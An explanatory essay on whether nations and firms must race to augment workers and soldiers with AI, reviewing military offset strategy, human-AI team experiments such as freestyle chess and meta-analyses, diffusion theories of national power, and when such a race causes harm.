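# The race to augment people with AI: competition between nations and firms, and when it does harm

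## What the claim says and where it came from

Many governments, armed forces and companies believe that whoever best combines their people with artificial intelligence (AI) will lead in the coming decades. The military version of this claim is that armies that pair soldiers and staff officers with AI will defeat armies that don't. The economic version is that firms and countries that give their workers AI will outgrow the rest. Both versions are about using AI, but people often confuse this contest with the one among a handful of companies and states to build the most capable models. A country that falls behind in building models could still do well in using them, by buying or copying what others have built.

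The claim is older than today's AI. Around 1960, researchers in the United States proposed a partnership between people and computers to help anyone with a hard problem. In 2015 a senior official at the US Department of Defense described the partnership instead as a contest between armed forces. By 2021 British and German defence planners wrote that countries might have to take part or lose influence, and that a new arms race could follow.

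### Terms

Augmentation means using AI to raise what a person can do while the person still does part of the task, whereas automation means having AI do the task in the person's place. For example, a translator who reworks a language model's first draft is using AI for augmentation. A restaurant that prints the model's translation of its menu without editing it has automated the translator's job.

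The line between augmentation and automation blurs when a programmer has an AI agent (a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself) write all the code and only approves the result. If she reads the code, understands it and sends some of it back, she is still judging the work, and it is fair to call this augmentation. If she approves whatever arrives, her employer has automated the programming and her approval is a formality. One can't tell these cases apart by her job title, and has to ask whether the code would come out differently without her. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described large computer-centred systems that he did not count as partnerships. Their operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate, and he wrote that "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped."

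Adoption happens when a person, firm or public body starts using a technology regularly. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a whole economy or armed force. A clinic that starts using AI to write up its consultations has adopted it, and the technology has diffused once most clinics in the country, including small rural ones, do the same. A company that buys an AI licence for every employee is a borderline case if few of them ever open the program. It will probably appear in surveys as an adopter, though its work has changed little.

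Competition is the broadest of the three words for rivalry. Two bakeries on one street compete, and both may make a decent living. A race is a contest in which the reward depends on being early or ahead of rivals, as well as on how well one does. The bakeries would be in a race if a supermarket promised its only bread contract to the first one able to deliver five hundred loaves a day. An arms race is a race between states, or other armed groups, in which each builds up its military strength because the other does. If two neighbouring armies both buy AI software to schedule lorry repairs because it saves them money, their purchases rise together, but neither would stop if the other did, so they are not in an arms race. They enter one when the generals on either side start to justify the next purchase by what the other army is buying.

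### How a partnership became a contest

Licklider's case for a partnership between people and computers began in 1957, when he tracked his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but the pattern suggested a division of labour to him. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare events that no one had programmed for, while the computer did the routine work in between. He expected such a pair to do intellectual work much more effectively than a person alone.

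From the start, Licklider limited his claim that people with computers do best to a period of time. He was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, and expected the partnership to be useful before then. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

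Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, supplied the word "augmentation". In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined the aim as increasing the capability of people such as diplomats, executives, lawyers and scientists to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. In one example, an architect sketches a building on a hillside, asks the computer to show it from the road above, and learns that one window will throw glare at drivers on midsummer mornings. Engelbart proposed to improve more than the computer. He counted four means of augmentation (physical tools, language, methods of work and training) and treated the trained person together with all of them as one system. On this view, an organisation that buys the tool but keeps its old methods and training gets only a fraction of the possible improvement.

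Both men presented augmentation as a benefit. Engelbart argued that humanity's problems were growing in complexity and urgency faster than its means of solving them, and he hoped augmentation would help a "problem-laden world". On this view, one person's improvement takes nothing from anyone else.

The military did fund some of this work and supply examples for it. Engelbart wrote his report under contract to the US Air Force. To show why people need quick interaction with computers, Licklider described a commander who takes his problem to a programmer and waits a week for the printout, by which time the battle is over. He later became the first director of an office that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency set up in 1962 as a step towards a flexible system of military command and control (Kita, 2003, *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*). Engelbart's work also hints at rivalry.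 He wanted to augment computer programmers first, partly because they would then build better tools for augmenting people, and each gain would help to produce the next. He offered this as a research strategy, but a reader who worries about rivals could take it as a reason to start before they do. A year later Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, predicted that "competitively minded individuals" would create a market for the more radical equipment.

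On the other side of Stanford's campus, the computer scientist John McCarthy was trying to build a machine to replicate human abilities, also with Pentagon money. The journalist John Markoff has long described the two laboratories as pursuing rival visions, one of extending the mind and the other of replacing it. In *Two computer scientists, two visions*, Markoff (2024) adds that if each person can do more, an employer may need fewer of them, a point that enthusiasts for augmentation tend to leave out. A task can therefore count as augmentation for the worker who keeps it even if her colleague loses a job.

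Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense in 2015 and 2016, introduced the element of competition with his "Third Offset Strategy". In Pentagon usage, an offset makes up for an opponent's larger numbers with better technology and new forms of organisation. The first, in the 1950s, relied on battlefield nuclear weapons, and the second, from the 1970s, on precision-guided ones. By 2015 Work thought that Russia and China were close to matching the United States in guided weapons. In London that September, he said the third offset would rest on "human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming", according to Defense News' *Human-Machine Collaboration Could Be Key to Offset Strategy* (2015).

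In November he set out what he meant, in a conversation that appears in the US Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*. There were five building blocks:

- learning machines that respond to cyberattacks or incoming missiles faster than a person can
- machines that help people make better decisions faster
- assisted operations, such as wearable electronics and combat apps for soldiers
- teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles
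- autonomous weapons

He gave the most weight to the second item, and cited a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. Work's slogan was about people, but the first and last items on the list are much closer to automation than to augmentation.

A speech of 14 December 2015, published as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, shows most clearly how the argument moves from the benefits of AI to competition over it. Work quoted a bank's report on robotics and AI, which advised businesses that "early adoption will be a key comparative advantage" and that laggards would become less competitive. He said this conclusion "applies directly to the military competition we find ourselves in". This is weak support for a national strategy, because the advice concerned factories and finance, and Work offered no evidence that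 early adopters gain the same advantage in war. He did acknowledge uncertainty about the technology itself, saying that the Pentagon's scientific advisers believed AI had reached a turning point but could not prove it.

By the following April he was recruiting allies. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, delivered in Brussels, Work told his audience that they were in a competition "whether you know it or not", and that competitors who used AI and autonomy "in a smart way" would gain a large operational advantage. He accepted that others would copy, since most of the technology came from commercial firms that sell worldwide. He called the copiers "fast followers" and wanted the United States and NATO to be the "fast leaders". He had already conceded in November that this time the lead would not last forty years. Because rivals can soon copy each advance, a country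 following this kind of strategy has to keep making new ones, with no natural end point.

Work consistently said the purpose was deterrence. He said the United States would stay so far ahead that no great power would risk a war, and that humans would always decide when to use lethal force. He may well have been sincere on both points, but a planner in Beijing or Moscow could still conclude from the same speeches that Washington intended to keep its superiority.

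The speeches are also ambiguous about whether the advantage comes from adopting early or adopting well. The bank advised adopting early, but Work's favourite historical example supports adopting well. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*, a report on the November speech, describes how France had more tanks than Germany in 1940, and better-armoured ones, but lost because it had not thought of using them for rapid manoeuvre and so had not put radios in them. In the same article, Paul Scharre, a military analyst and former colleague of Work, says that anyone can copy software, but good people, training, doctrine and experimentation are hard to replicate. He thought America's main advantage was its people and its main disadvantage was its institutions, with a defence bureaucracy that moved "at a glacial pace".

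The fullest official statement of the claim is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), written by planners from the British and German defence ministries. It said that victory in future wars would go to those who most effectively integrate people and machines, not to those with the most advanced technology. It went well beyond Work in arguing that countries might need to develop and use augmentation or risk "surrendering influence, prosperity and security to those who will". The two generals who signed the foreword added that potential adversaries were already developing such capabilities and would not observe the same ethical and legal limits. *MOD's Universal Soldier* (2021), a UK Strategic Command blog post from the following month, made the point about rivals more bluntly, saying that those who can use the technology have the advantage over "those that cannot or will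 not".

But the planners also wrote that governments and international bodies were already failing to keep pace with technology. They said augmentation could bring a new arms race and tension within and between states unless governments managed it through early and regular dialogue. They also warned against relying too heavily on machines, citing Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 overrode a warning system that had wrongly reported an American missile attack.

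The document uses "augmentation" to mean any use of science to improve human performance, and most of its pages concern the body, including gene editing, brain interfaces, exoskeletons, sleep and nutrition. AI is one of many methods it covers. The planners reached their conclusions by imagining a set of futures out to 2050 and listing the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in each, so the famous sentence about who will win wars is a judgement, not a finding. The opening pages also carry a disclaimer that none of it is official policy. The idea has continued to spread despite these limits. The American military's Air University Press has since published *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025), with a subtitle to the effect that the "mind-tech nexus" will win future wars, and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy builds on the same idea.

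### The two arguments

Stripped of its military detail, the case for racing runs as follows.

1. People who work with AI outperform people who work without it, and also outperform AI that works without people.
2. The advantage is relative, which means that what counts is one's position against rivals, and it goes to whoever adopts best.
3. So nations and firms must compete to adopt.

Experiments can test the first premise, at least for particular tasks and models. Both halves of it matter, because if AI alone did better than a person working with AI, as Licklider expected it eventually would, it would make more sense to automate the work than to compete to augment people. Even if the premise holds for individuals, the conclusion about nations and firms may not follow, since a faster accountant does not necessarily make a company richer, let alone a country stronger.

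The second premise is true of some uses of AI and false of others. A trading firm that reads the news a second sooner profits only while its rivals are slower, whereas a hospital that finds tumours earlier still benefits after every other hospital catches up. The word "best" is also ambiguous. If it means most skilfully, the argument supports competition, and a patient adopter that trains its people first may win. The argument supports a race only if adopting early brings a reward of its own. Work's speeches and the British and German report shift between these meanings.

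The case that the race does harm has a different shape.

1. Those who hurry pay for speed with care: they test less, train their people less or supervise the machines less.
2. Much of the damage that follows is external harm, which falls on people other than the one who decided to hurry.
3. No one can safely slow down alone, because rivals would pull ahead.
4. So each hurries, although all would be better off if all took more care.

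Suppose two courier firms are about to give their drivers an AI assistant that changes their routes and talks to them on the road. A month of trials would show that it distracts drivers at junctions. But a firm that ran the trials would lose customers to the other while it ran them, and the people hit by distracted drivers are mostly pedestrians, so both firms skip the trials. After enough accidents, the city bans the assistants, and both firms are worse off than if both had waited.

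The argument depends on each of its premises. If the trials took an afternoon, testing would barely delay either firm, and both would do it. If each firm bore all the harm from its own accidents, each would have its own reason to test. If customers did not mind waiting a month, the more careful firm could release second without losing them. Formal models state these conditions more exactly, but even this rough version shows that neither speed nor rivalry alone makes a race harmful.

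The British and German planners nearly made this second argument. They clearly believed the third premise, since they feared what would happen to countries that held back. But they proposed dialogue as the remedy, which is worthwhile only if rivals can slow down together even where none can do so alone.

The two arguments conflict, but the second depends partly on the first. The relative advantage in the first argument is the main reason for the third premise of the second, because the more a firm or a country loses by being behind, the harder it is to pause. Someone who urges a race because laggards will lose everything has therefore already accepted much of the case that the race is dangerous. Where the gains are not relative, as in the tumour example, the hospital has little to fear from a neighbour that adopts first, so it can take its extra month of testing.

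## Do people with AI outperform people or machines alone?

In 2015, Robert Work cited a chess tournament from ten years earlier as his evidence for pairing people with machines. Chess is a good test of whether people with machines outperform either alone, because results are exact and computers kept improving after the tournament, so one can track how much the human partner added over time.

### Freestyle chess

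Computers had already overtaken people at chess when the tournament took place. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Kasparov (2010) later wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that a $50 program could by then crush most grandmasters, the players with the game's highest title. In 1998 he played a match against another grandmaster, Veselin Topalov, in which each could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov without computers, but with them the two drew 3–3. Kasparov said the machine had nullified his advantage in calculating tactics, as quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Kasparov on the Human and the Machine* (2010).

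Entrants in the PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament, which finished online in June 2005, could take any help they liked from people or machines. Two Hydra machines, which ran on 16 and 32 processors with purpose-built chess hardware, failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). In the final, the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, working with a strong human colleague and computers, lost by 2.5 points to 1.5 to an anonymous team called ZackS. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire who used three ordinary computers. Some of the grandmasters they competed against had ratings about 1,000 points above theirs.

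The pair explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from their own experience or because their engines (chess-playing programs) agreed on them. They then analysed different lines separately and compared the engines' evaluations. They had studied how each engine evaluated different types of position, and they tried to look further ahead than the engines calculated. Stephen had practised the opening of the decisive game hundreds of times. Later in that game, almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move, but the two chose a queen move instead. It would force Dobrov to misplace his own queen if he followed the only plan they thought made sense for him.

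In a passage reproduced in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, Kasparov concluded that a "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human who used a machine with a worse process. This fits Engelbart's view that the tool brings only part of the improvement, and methods and training the rest. But one tournament with a four-game final is limited evidence for that conclusion. Cramton and Stephen were weak only when playing unaided, and they knew openings and how their engines played unusually well. An entry built on Hydra won the next tournament in the series.

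Kasparov repeated the formula in his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, reviewed in strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) later compared the same 112 players in ordinary, "centaur" and engine chess. In centaur chess, a player may consult an engine at any time. In engine chess, a person chooses and tunes an engine that then plays by itself. In ordinary games between 2000 and 2017, an extra 183 rating points (one standard deviation) made a player about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, that advantage almost disappeared. Draws made up 39 per cent of ordinary games, 54 per cent of centaur games and 77 per cent of engine games. The rate of bad moves in centaur games was about a sixth of the rate in ordinary games.

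Some players were consistently better than others at working with engines, but this skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to chess ability. This supports half of Kasparov's conclusion, that process helps determine which human-computer pairs do better. It doesn't show whether a pair beats an engine alone.

Correspondence chess gives the human partner the best chance to contribute, because players have days to think about each move and may use engines throughout. The winner of the 28th world final told ChessBase that success meant feeding the computer more good ideas than one's opponent did (reported in The Washington Times, 2016). A few years later, players had less room to contribute ideas. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the 32nd championship. In a 2017 game he had surprised the reigning Russian champion with a bishop move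 that engines had overlooked because, at a shallow depth, it seemed to lose a piece. In the world final he spent 37 moves manoeuvring an opponent into advancing a single pawn, then saw that the next stage of his plan would take more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and let the game end in a draw. He took the title with two wins, one of them because of a clerical error. He thinks this kind of slow manoeuvring may be the main hope people have left.

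About 87 per cent of games in both of those finals were draws. But a Chess.com forum post, *32nd iccf wc statistics*, notes that one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the later final. Without his games, 116 of 120 were draws. Draws alone do not prove that the person adds nothing, since the contributions of two equally helpful people would cancel out. A 2017 freestyle tournament provides more direct evidence. An engine playing alone won it, and the best human-computer team came third. This is again only one tournament, but anyone who accepts the 2005 result as evidence should accept this one too.

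### Better than the person, or better than both

Kasparov's formula conflates two comparisons. One is between a person with AI and a person without it, and the other is between the pair and whichever of the two does better alone. Even when AI helps a person a great deal, the pair can easily fail to outperform the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews and, in a separate task, to classify images of birds. Both tasks had the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy.

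| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the reviews, people with AI were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone but four points less accurate than AI alone. A company selling the tool could still honestly advertise the 14-point gain. On the birds, people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

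Their own study was a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. They used Hedges' g to put accuracy, error and quality on one scale. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

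On average, people with AI outperform people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. But the pairs did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Pairs outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Pairs also did worse than the better of the two on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. They did better when creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image, but that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

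Few of those experiments used generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at experiments that did and found much the same pattern. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outliers removed.

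The finding that AI helps people is the better supported of the two, because it rests on 451 experiments. However, the smaller experiments reported larger effects, so the average may be too high. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and they may not be typical. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and extraction for the 2026 study. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, and an agent from another company's model family agreed with 83 to 90 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include. Because the study included only peer-reviewed papers, many of the experiments probably used outdated models.

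It is also a little unfair to compare a human-AI pair with whichever of the two does better alone. Researchers identify the better performer afterwards, but a hospital has to decide beforehand whether to trust the doctor or the machine. Picking the higher of two measured scores also tends to favour one raised by luck. Neither analysis covers tasks that people and AI can do together but that one of them can't attempt alone. I would still take the result seriously, because the bias from picking the better performer afterwards would be largest where people and AI score about the same, and the losses in the 2024 study came where the AI was ahead.

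In medicine, people working with AI sometimes outperform both people and AI alone, but not always. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (*The Atlantic*, 2025), the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika cite a study of each outcome. In one, an AI tool read scans better than two-thirds of radiologists did, but giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, because they often overrode it when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure. In the other, of 2,133 medical cases, doctors and AI together were more accurate than either alone, since each tended to catch what the other missed. Autor and Manyika blame the radiology result on the tool's design. Its makers had built it to read scans in the radiologist's place, so a radiologist who disagreed with it could not question it or tell it about the patient's history.

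The 2026 analysis gives some support to Kasparov's emphasis on process. Pairs did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain this, and the 2024 study found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. In most research, the person and the AI each make the whole decision and the person then chooses between their answers, which may be a poor way to use either of them.

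### From faster workers to better firms

Even if AI makes each worker better at her task, her employer may gain little. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that experiments of this kind do not establish how collaboration affects an organisation's performance, and the improvement can be lost at several points before it reaches the company's accounts.

Most products require many tasks, and AI may speed up only one of them. If that task takes up a share *s* of the total working time, and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the whole job becomes

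1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. Take a software firm whose staff spend 30 per cent of their time writing code and the rest finding out what customers want, testing, fixing faults and getting approval. If AI doubles the speed of writing, the firm works about 18 per cent faster. If the code appeared instantly, it would work about 43 per cent faster and no more.

This calculation assumes that the other tasks take as long as before, but they may take longer because someone has to check the AI's output. If the new code makes the other tasks take a fifth longer, nearly all of the 18 per cent gain disappears. A manager who counts lines of code would still see output double. Autor and Manyika make a similar point about novices, who struggle to spot an AI's mistakes and can lose all the time they saved if they check every suggestion.

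A firm can also produce more without selling more. A games studio that releases twice as many titles will not attract twice as many players, because players have limited free time. The studio could instead cut staff and make the same number of games for less money, which would raise profits but not output. Surveys of managers about whether AI has made their teams more productive can easily mix these outcomes up.

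A firm's profits from AI also depend on whether its rivals use it. If every game studio buys the same tool, each can afford to charge less, and competition may pass most of the gain to players. Krakowski and colleagues saw something like this in chess. Anyone could get a strong engine, so having one gave no lasting advantage, but skill in using one did. They concede that chess is far better defined than business, but the same reasoning applies to any AI product that competitors can buy on the same terms. AI could therefore make a country richer through lower prices without raising profits at most of the firms that adopt it.

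Evidence about individual tasks supports the claim that workers with AI outperform workers without it, at least on average. To show that firms with AI outgrow other firms, researchers would have to measure finished products, sales and profits, and compare adopters with similar firms that had not adopted AI. Even then, a well-managed firm may adopt AI early and grow quickly for other reasons.

### If AI overtakes the pair

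Once AI alone does better than a person working with it, a race to augment people becomes a race to automate their work. The two meta-analyses suggest that firms can find this point hard to notice. In both, AI improved people's results most where it was stronger than they were, but in the 2024 study, the pair did worse than the AI alone in those cases. A large productivity gain can therefore mean either that the AI is helping the worker or that it would do better without her, and a firm can't tell which unless it also tests the AI alone.

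The answer also changes as models improve. An AI may at first be worse than people at a task but still help them, then become better than they are, so that overruling it makes the results less accurate. People can get better at using AI too, or move to other parts of the work, as chess players did when they turned to choosing and tuning engines. But that left them with much less to do during the game.

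Autor and Manyika object that automating too early is usually worse than collaborating. They argue that an automation tool has to work almost perfectly, whereas a stethoscope helps a doctor even though it is far from infallible. They cite a factory that General Motors opened in Michigan in 1984 and intended to run with almost no people. The robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another, and the company closed the plant in 1992. An AI that outperforms a human-AI team on average could still be the wrong choice if its rare errors are much more serious than the team's.

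Vaccaro and colleagues add that some work can't be fully automated for legal, ethical or safety reasons, and in those cases it is more useful to compare people using AI with people working alone. But competition makes it harder to keep people for these reasons. Imagine two insurers that use the same AI to assess claims. One pays staff to review every decision, which takes longer, and the staff occasionally overrule the AI when it is right. The other lets the AI decide alone. In an ordinary year the second insurer is cheaper, faster and slightly more accurate. The reviewers might be useful after a flood unlike any in the AI's training data, but only if the first insurer is still in business by then.

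## Does national power go to the country that spreads AI furthest?

Even when competition passes the gains from AI on to customers and leaves firms' profits flat, the country gets more from the same amount of work. If this happened in farming, banking, freight and hospitals, the whole economy would become more productive, and the gap between it and economies without these gains might widen over decades.

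Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, built a theory of national power on this idea in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He asked why technological revolutions lifted some great powers above others, and concluded that spreading new technologies through their whole economies mattered much more than inventing them.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Applied to AI, his argument runs as follows.

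1. AI is a general-purpose technology, as electricity and the computer were.
2. Such technologies raise productivity mostly through decades of use across many industries, so a country gains little lasting advantage from inventing them first.
3. They spread furthest in countries whose schools, universities and professional bodies teach large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply them.
4. A country that becomes more productive across its whole economy gains power over its rivals.

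Economists call a technology general-purpose if many industries can use it, it keeps improving, and the industries that use it have to invent things of their own to get the full benefit. The last condition explains why factories took decades to switch to electric motors. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David estimated that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and only about half in 1919. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who first bought electric motors put one large motor where the engine had been, and saved little. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in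 the order of the work and use cheaper single-storey buildings.

Ding cares more about ordinary engineers than about famous inventors because engineers had to redesign all those factories. He uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the courses that train engineers, the links between universities and firms, and the technical standards that let engineers apply one industry's solutions in another. For AI, the equivalent of these engineers might be a programmer who can connect a language model to a county hospital's patient records. Ding, who comes from Iowa, says the competition is over whether small businesses there can use what the country's top firms and universities have developed.

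He gives less attention to how productivity leads to power. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he called economic power the most "fungible" kind, because a country can convert it into military strength, and said sustained growth also improves a country's reputation abroad. This is a reasonable generalisation, but governments can choose not to convert wealth into military strength, as Japan did when it kept its armed forces small during its decades of wealth after the Second World War.

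Ding wrote the book to challenge leading-sector theory, an older view that power goes to the country that dominates the most important new industry of its time. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the IMF's magazine, describes this theory as widely accepted.

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Soon after the breakthrough | Mostly decades later |
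| Where growth happens | In a few new industries | Across the economy |
| What the winner does best | Invents first and dominates exports | Gets many industries to use the technology |
| What to do about AI | Lead in models and chips | Train people to apply AI and help ordinary firms adopt it |

### Three industrial revolutions

Britain became the leading economic power in the decades after 1780. Leading-sector theorists credit its dominance of cotton textiles, the main export industry of the time. Ding credits the gradual spread of iron machinery through many trades. He argues that Britain had no clear lead over France in science or brilliant inventors, but had more mechanics and machine-makers who could build machinery and adapt it to new uses.

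Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which let American factories make interchangeable parts for guns, sewing machines and bicycles. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and the profession agreed on standards for parts such as screw threads, so a method that worked in one industry spread easily to others. The United States managed this while it still lagged behind Europe in much of basic science. If dominating new industries had decided the matter, Germany should have been the stronger challenger, since its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes and led in much of industrial chemistry.

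Japan's challenge to the United States is the closest parallel to current worries about AI, because many people made the leading-sector prediction at the time. As Wellisz recalls, American policymakers in the 1980s feared that Japan would become the leading economic power by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors, but it never did. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding's explanation is that American employers brought computers into far more kinds of work because the country had a broad base of software engineers and computer scientists, whereas Japan was good at innovating but failed to capitalise on it.

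In two of these three periods, a country dominated some of the most admired new industries without becoming the leading power. This is evidence against the view that a country's lead in AI models is enough to make it the leading power.

### Objections to the history

Three historical cases are too few to isolate the effect of diffusion, because each has other plausible explanations. Britain had cheap coal and a large overseas trade. The United States had a huge internal market and plenty of natural resources. Japan's share and property prices collapsed around 1990, and its population was ageing.

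Ding also had to decide which technology mattered most in each period, already knowing which countries had won. For the years before 1914 he chose machine tools over electricity, arguing that electricity spread too late to explain America's rise, and the dates support him. But an analyst deciding where to invest in 1890 might well have backed electricity, and a government choosing an AI strategy today is in the same position. Ding concedes in the book that forecasting technology is speculative, and his advice on AI depends on AI turning out to be the next general-purpose technology.

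Wide adoption may also be partly a result of economic strength, because a rich country can afford more engineering colleges and more machines. American wages were already high in the nineteenth century, which gave employers a reason to replace labour with machinery. Ding's statistical comparison of how countries adopted computers supports the link between software skills and adoption. This is some evidence for the third premise, but it doesn't establish that adoption then produced national power.

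Another possibility is that skills and growth have a common cause. Mint's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, an opinion piece, claims that no industrial revolution has ever emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism, because such revolutions need secure property rights, enforceable contracts and sustained consumer demand. If so, China could train millions of AI engineers and still see disappointing growth. But the historical claim is too strong. Few people in Britain could vote in 1800, and imperial Germany industrialised successfully with only limited democracy. The point about demand is harder to dismiss, since firms have little reason to make production more efficient if nobody will buy what they produce.

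AI might also spread much faster than electricity did. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* reports that about one in six people worldwide used generative AI by the end of 2025, about three years after ChatGPT came out. Most users already owned the phone or computer they needed, and didn't need new wiring. But asking a chatbot for a recipe is more like replacing a factory's steam engine with one big electric motor than like redesigning the factory. Redesigning workplaces, which is what matters in Ding's theory, may still take decades.

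### Why some armed forces can't absorb an innovation

Economic strength may not become military power if armed forces fail to use technology that their economies produce in abundance. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that whether a force adopts a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much organisational change it requires. Commercial uses for the technology can spread the cost. Organisational change is easier for a force that experiments, defines its purpose broadly and has not had too long to settle into fixed habits.

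Aircraft carriers require both a lot of money and major organizational change. A navy has to buy the ship and the aircraft, then train pilots, deck crews and commanders to work together in a way that no battleship required. The Royal Navy pioneered the carrier during the First World War, but Britain lost its lead despite having the money. Between the wars, its admirals mostly saw carriers as support for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies learned to use them as the main striking force.

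Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, costs very little but requires major organisational change. Several long-established armed groups, including the Provisional IRA, never adopted it, although they could easily have afforded it. Newer groups with fewer settled routines adopted it more readily, a pattern that money and technical knowledge can't explain.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He compared AI to the combustion engine or electricity, which armed forces use for many purposes, and argued that how long any lead lasted would depend on where the technology came from. If armies can adapt commercial AI, rivals will soon obtain similar systems, and the advantage will go to whoever reorganises best around them. If the important systems need specialised military research, the first country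 to build them could stay ahead for longer. Robert Work assumed that armies could adapt commercial AI when he made his remark about "fast followers".

Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument in *Engines of Power* (2021). They criticised military theorists for studying narrow inventions such as the aircraft carrier, and took electricity as their main case. Its military effects were broad and slow, and many were indirect, such as factories producing more for the war. On this account, an army benefits from a strong civilian industry in a technology even before the army changes how it fights.

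The two theories are compatible, but Horowitz's includes a condition that Ding's economic theory can leave out. A country might spread AI through every bank and warehouse and still have an army whose habits prevent it from using AI well.

### If AI speeds up its own improvement

The history may also be a poor guide because AI systems, unlike electric motors, already do some of the work of building their successors. If that work accelerates, a small lead in models could grow so quickly that no amount of adoption would make up for it.

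A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Let country A be *L* months ahead of country B in models, and let AI's usefulness to each adopting firm double every *D* months. If each country relies on its own models, a firm in A gains

2^(*L*/*D*)

times as much from AI as a similar firm in B. To get the same benefit relative to the size of its economy, B needs that many times A's share of adopters.

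If A has a six-month lead and usefulness doubles every year, A's AI is about 1.4 times as useful as B's. If 20 per cent of firms in A use AI, B catches up when 28 per cent of its firms do, which good training and cheap software might achieve. If usefulness doubles every two months, A's AI is 8 times as useful, and B would need an impossible 160 per cent of its firms to use AI. So Ding's advice is sound when models improve slowly compared with the length of the lead, but fails when they improve very fast.

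By late 2026, the American lead in models was fairly short. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the United States leads by six to nine months with seven times the computing power. A lead that stays at six months might suggest that breakthroughs are easy to copy and don't compound, although the same six months would be worth more if progress sped up.

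Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the disagreement over strategy to this question. Those who put frontier models first assume that breakthroughs will compound and be hard to copy. If rivals can copy each breakthrough within months, it makes more sense to concentrate on spreading existing AI.

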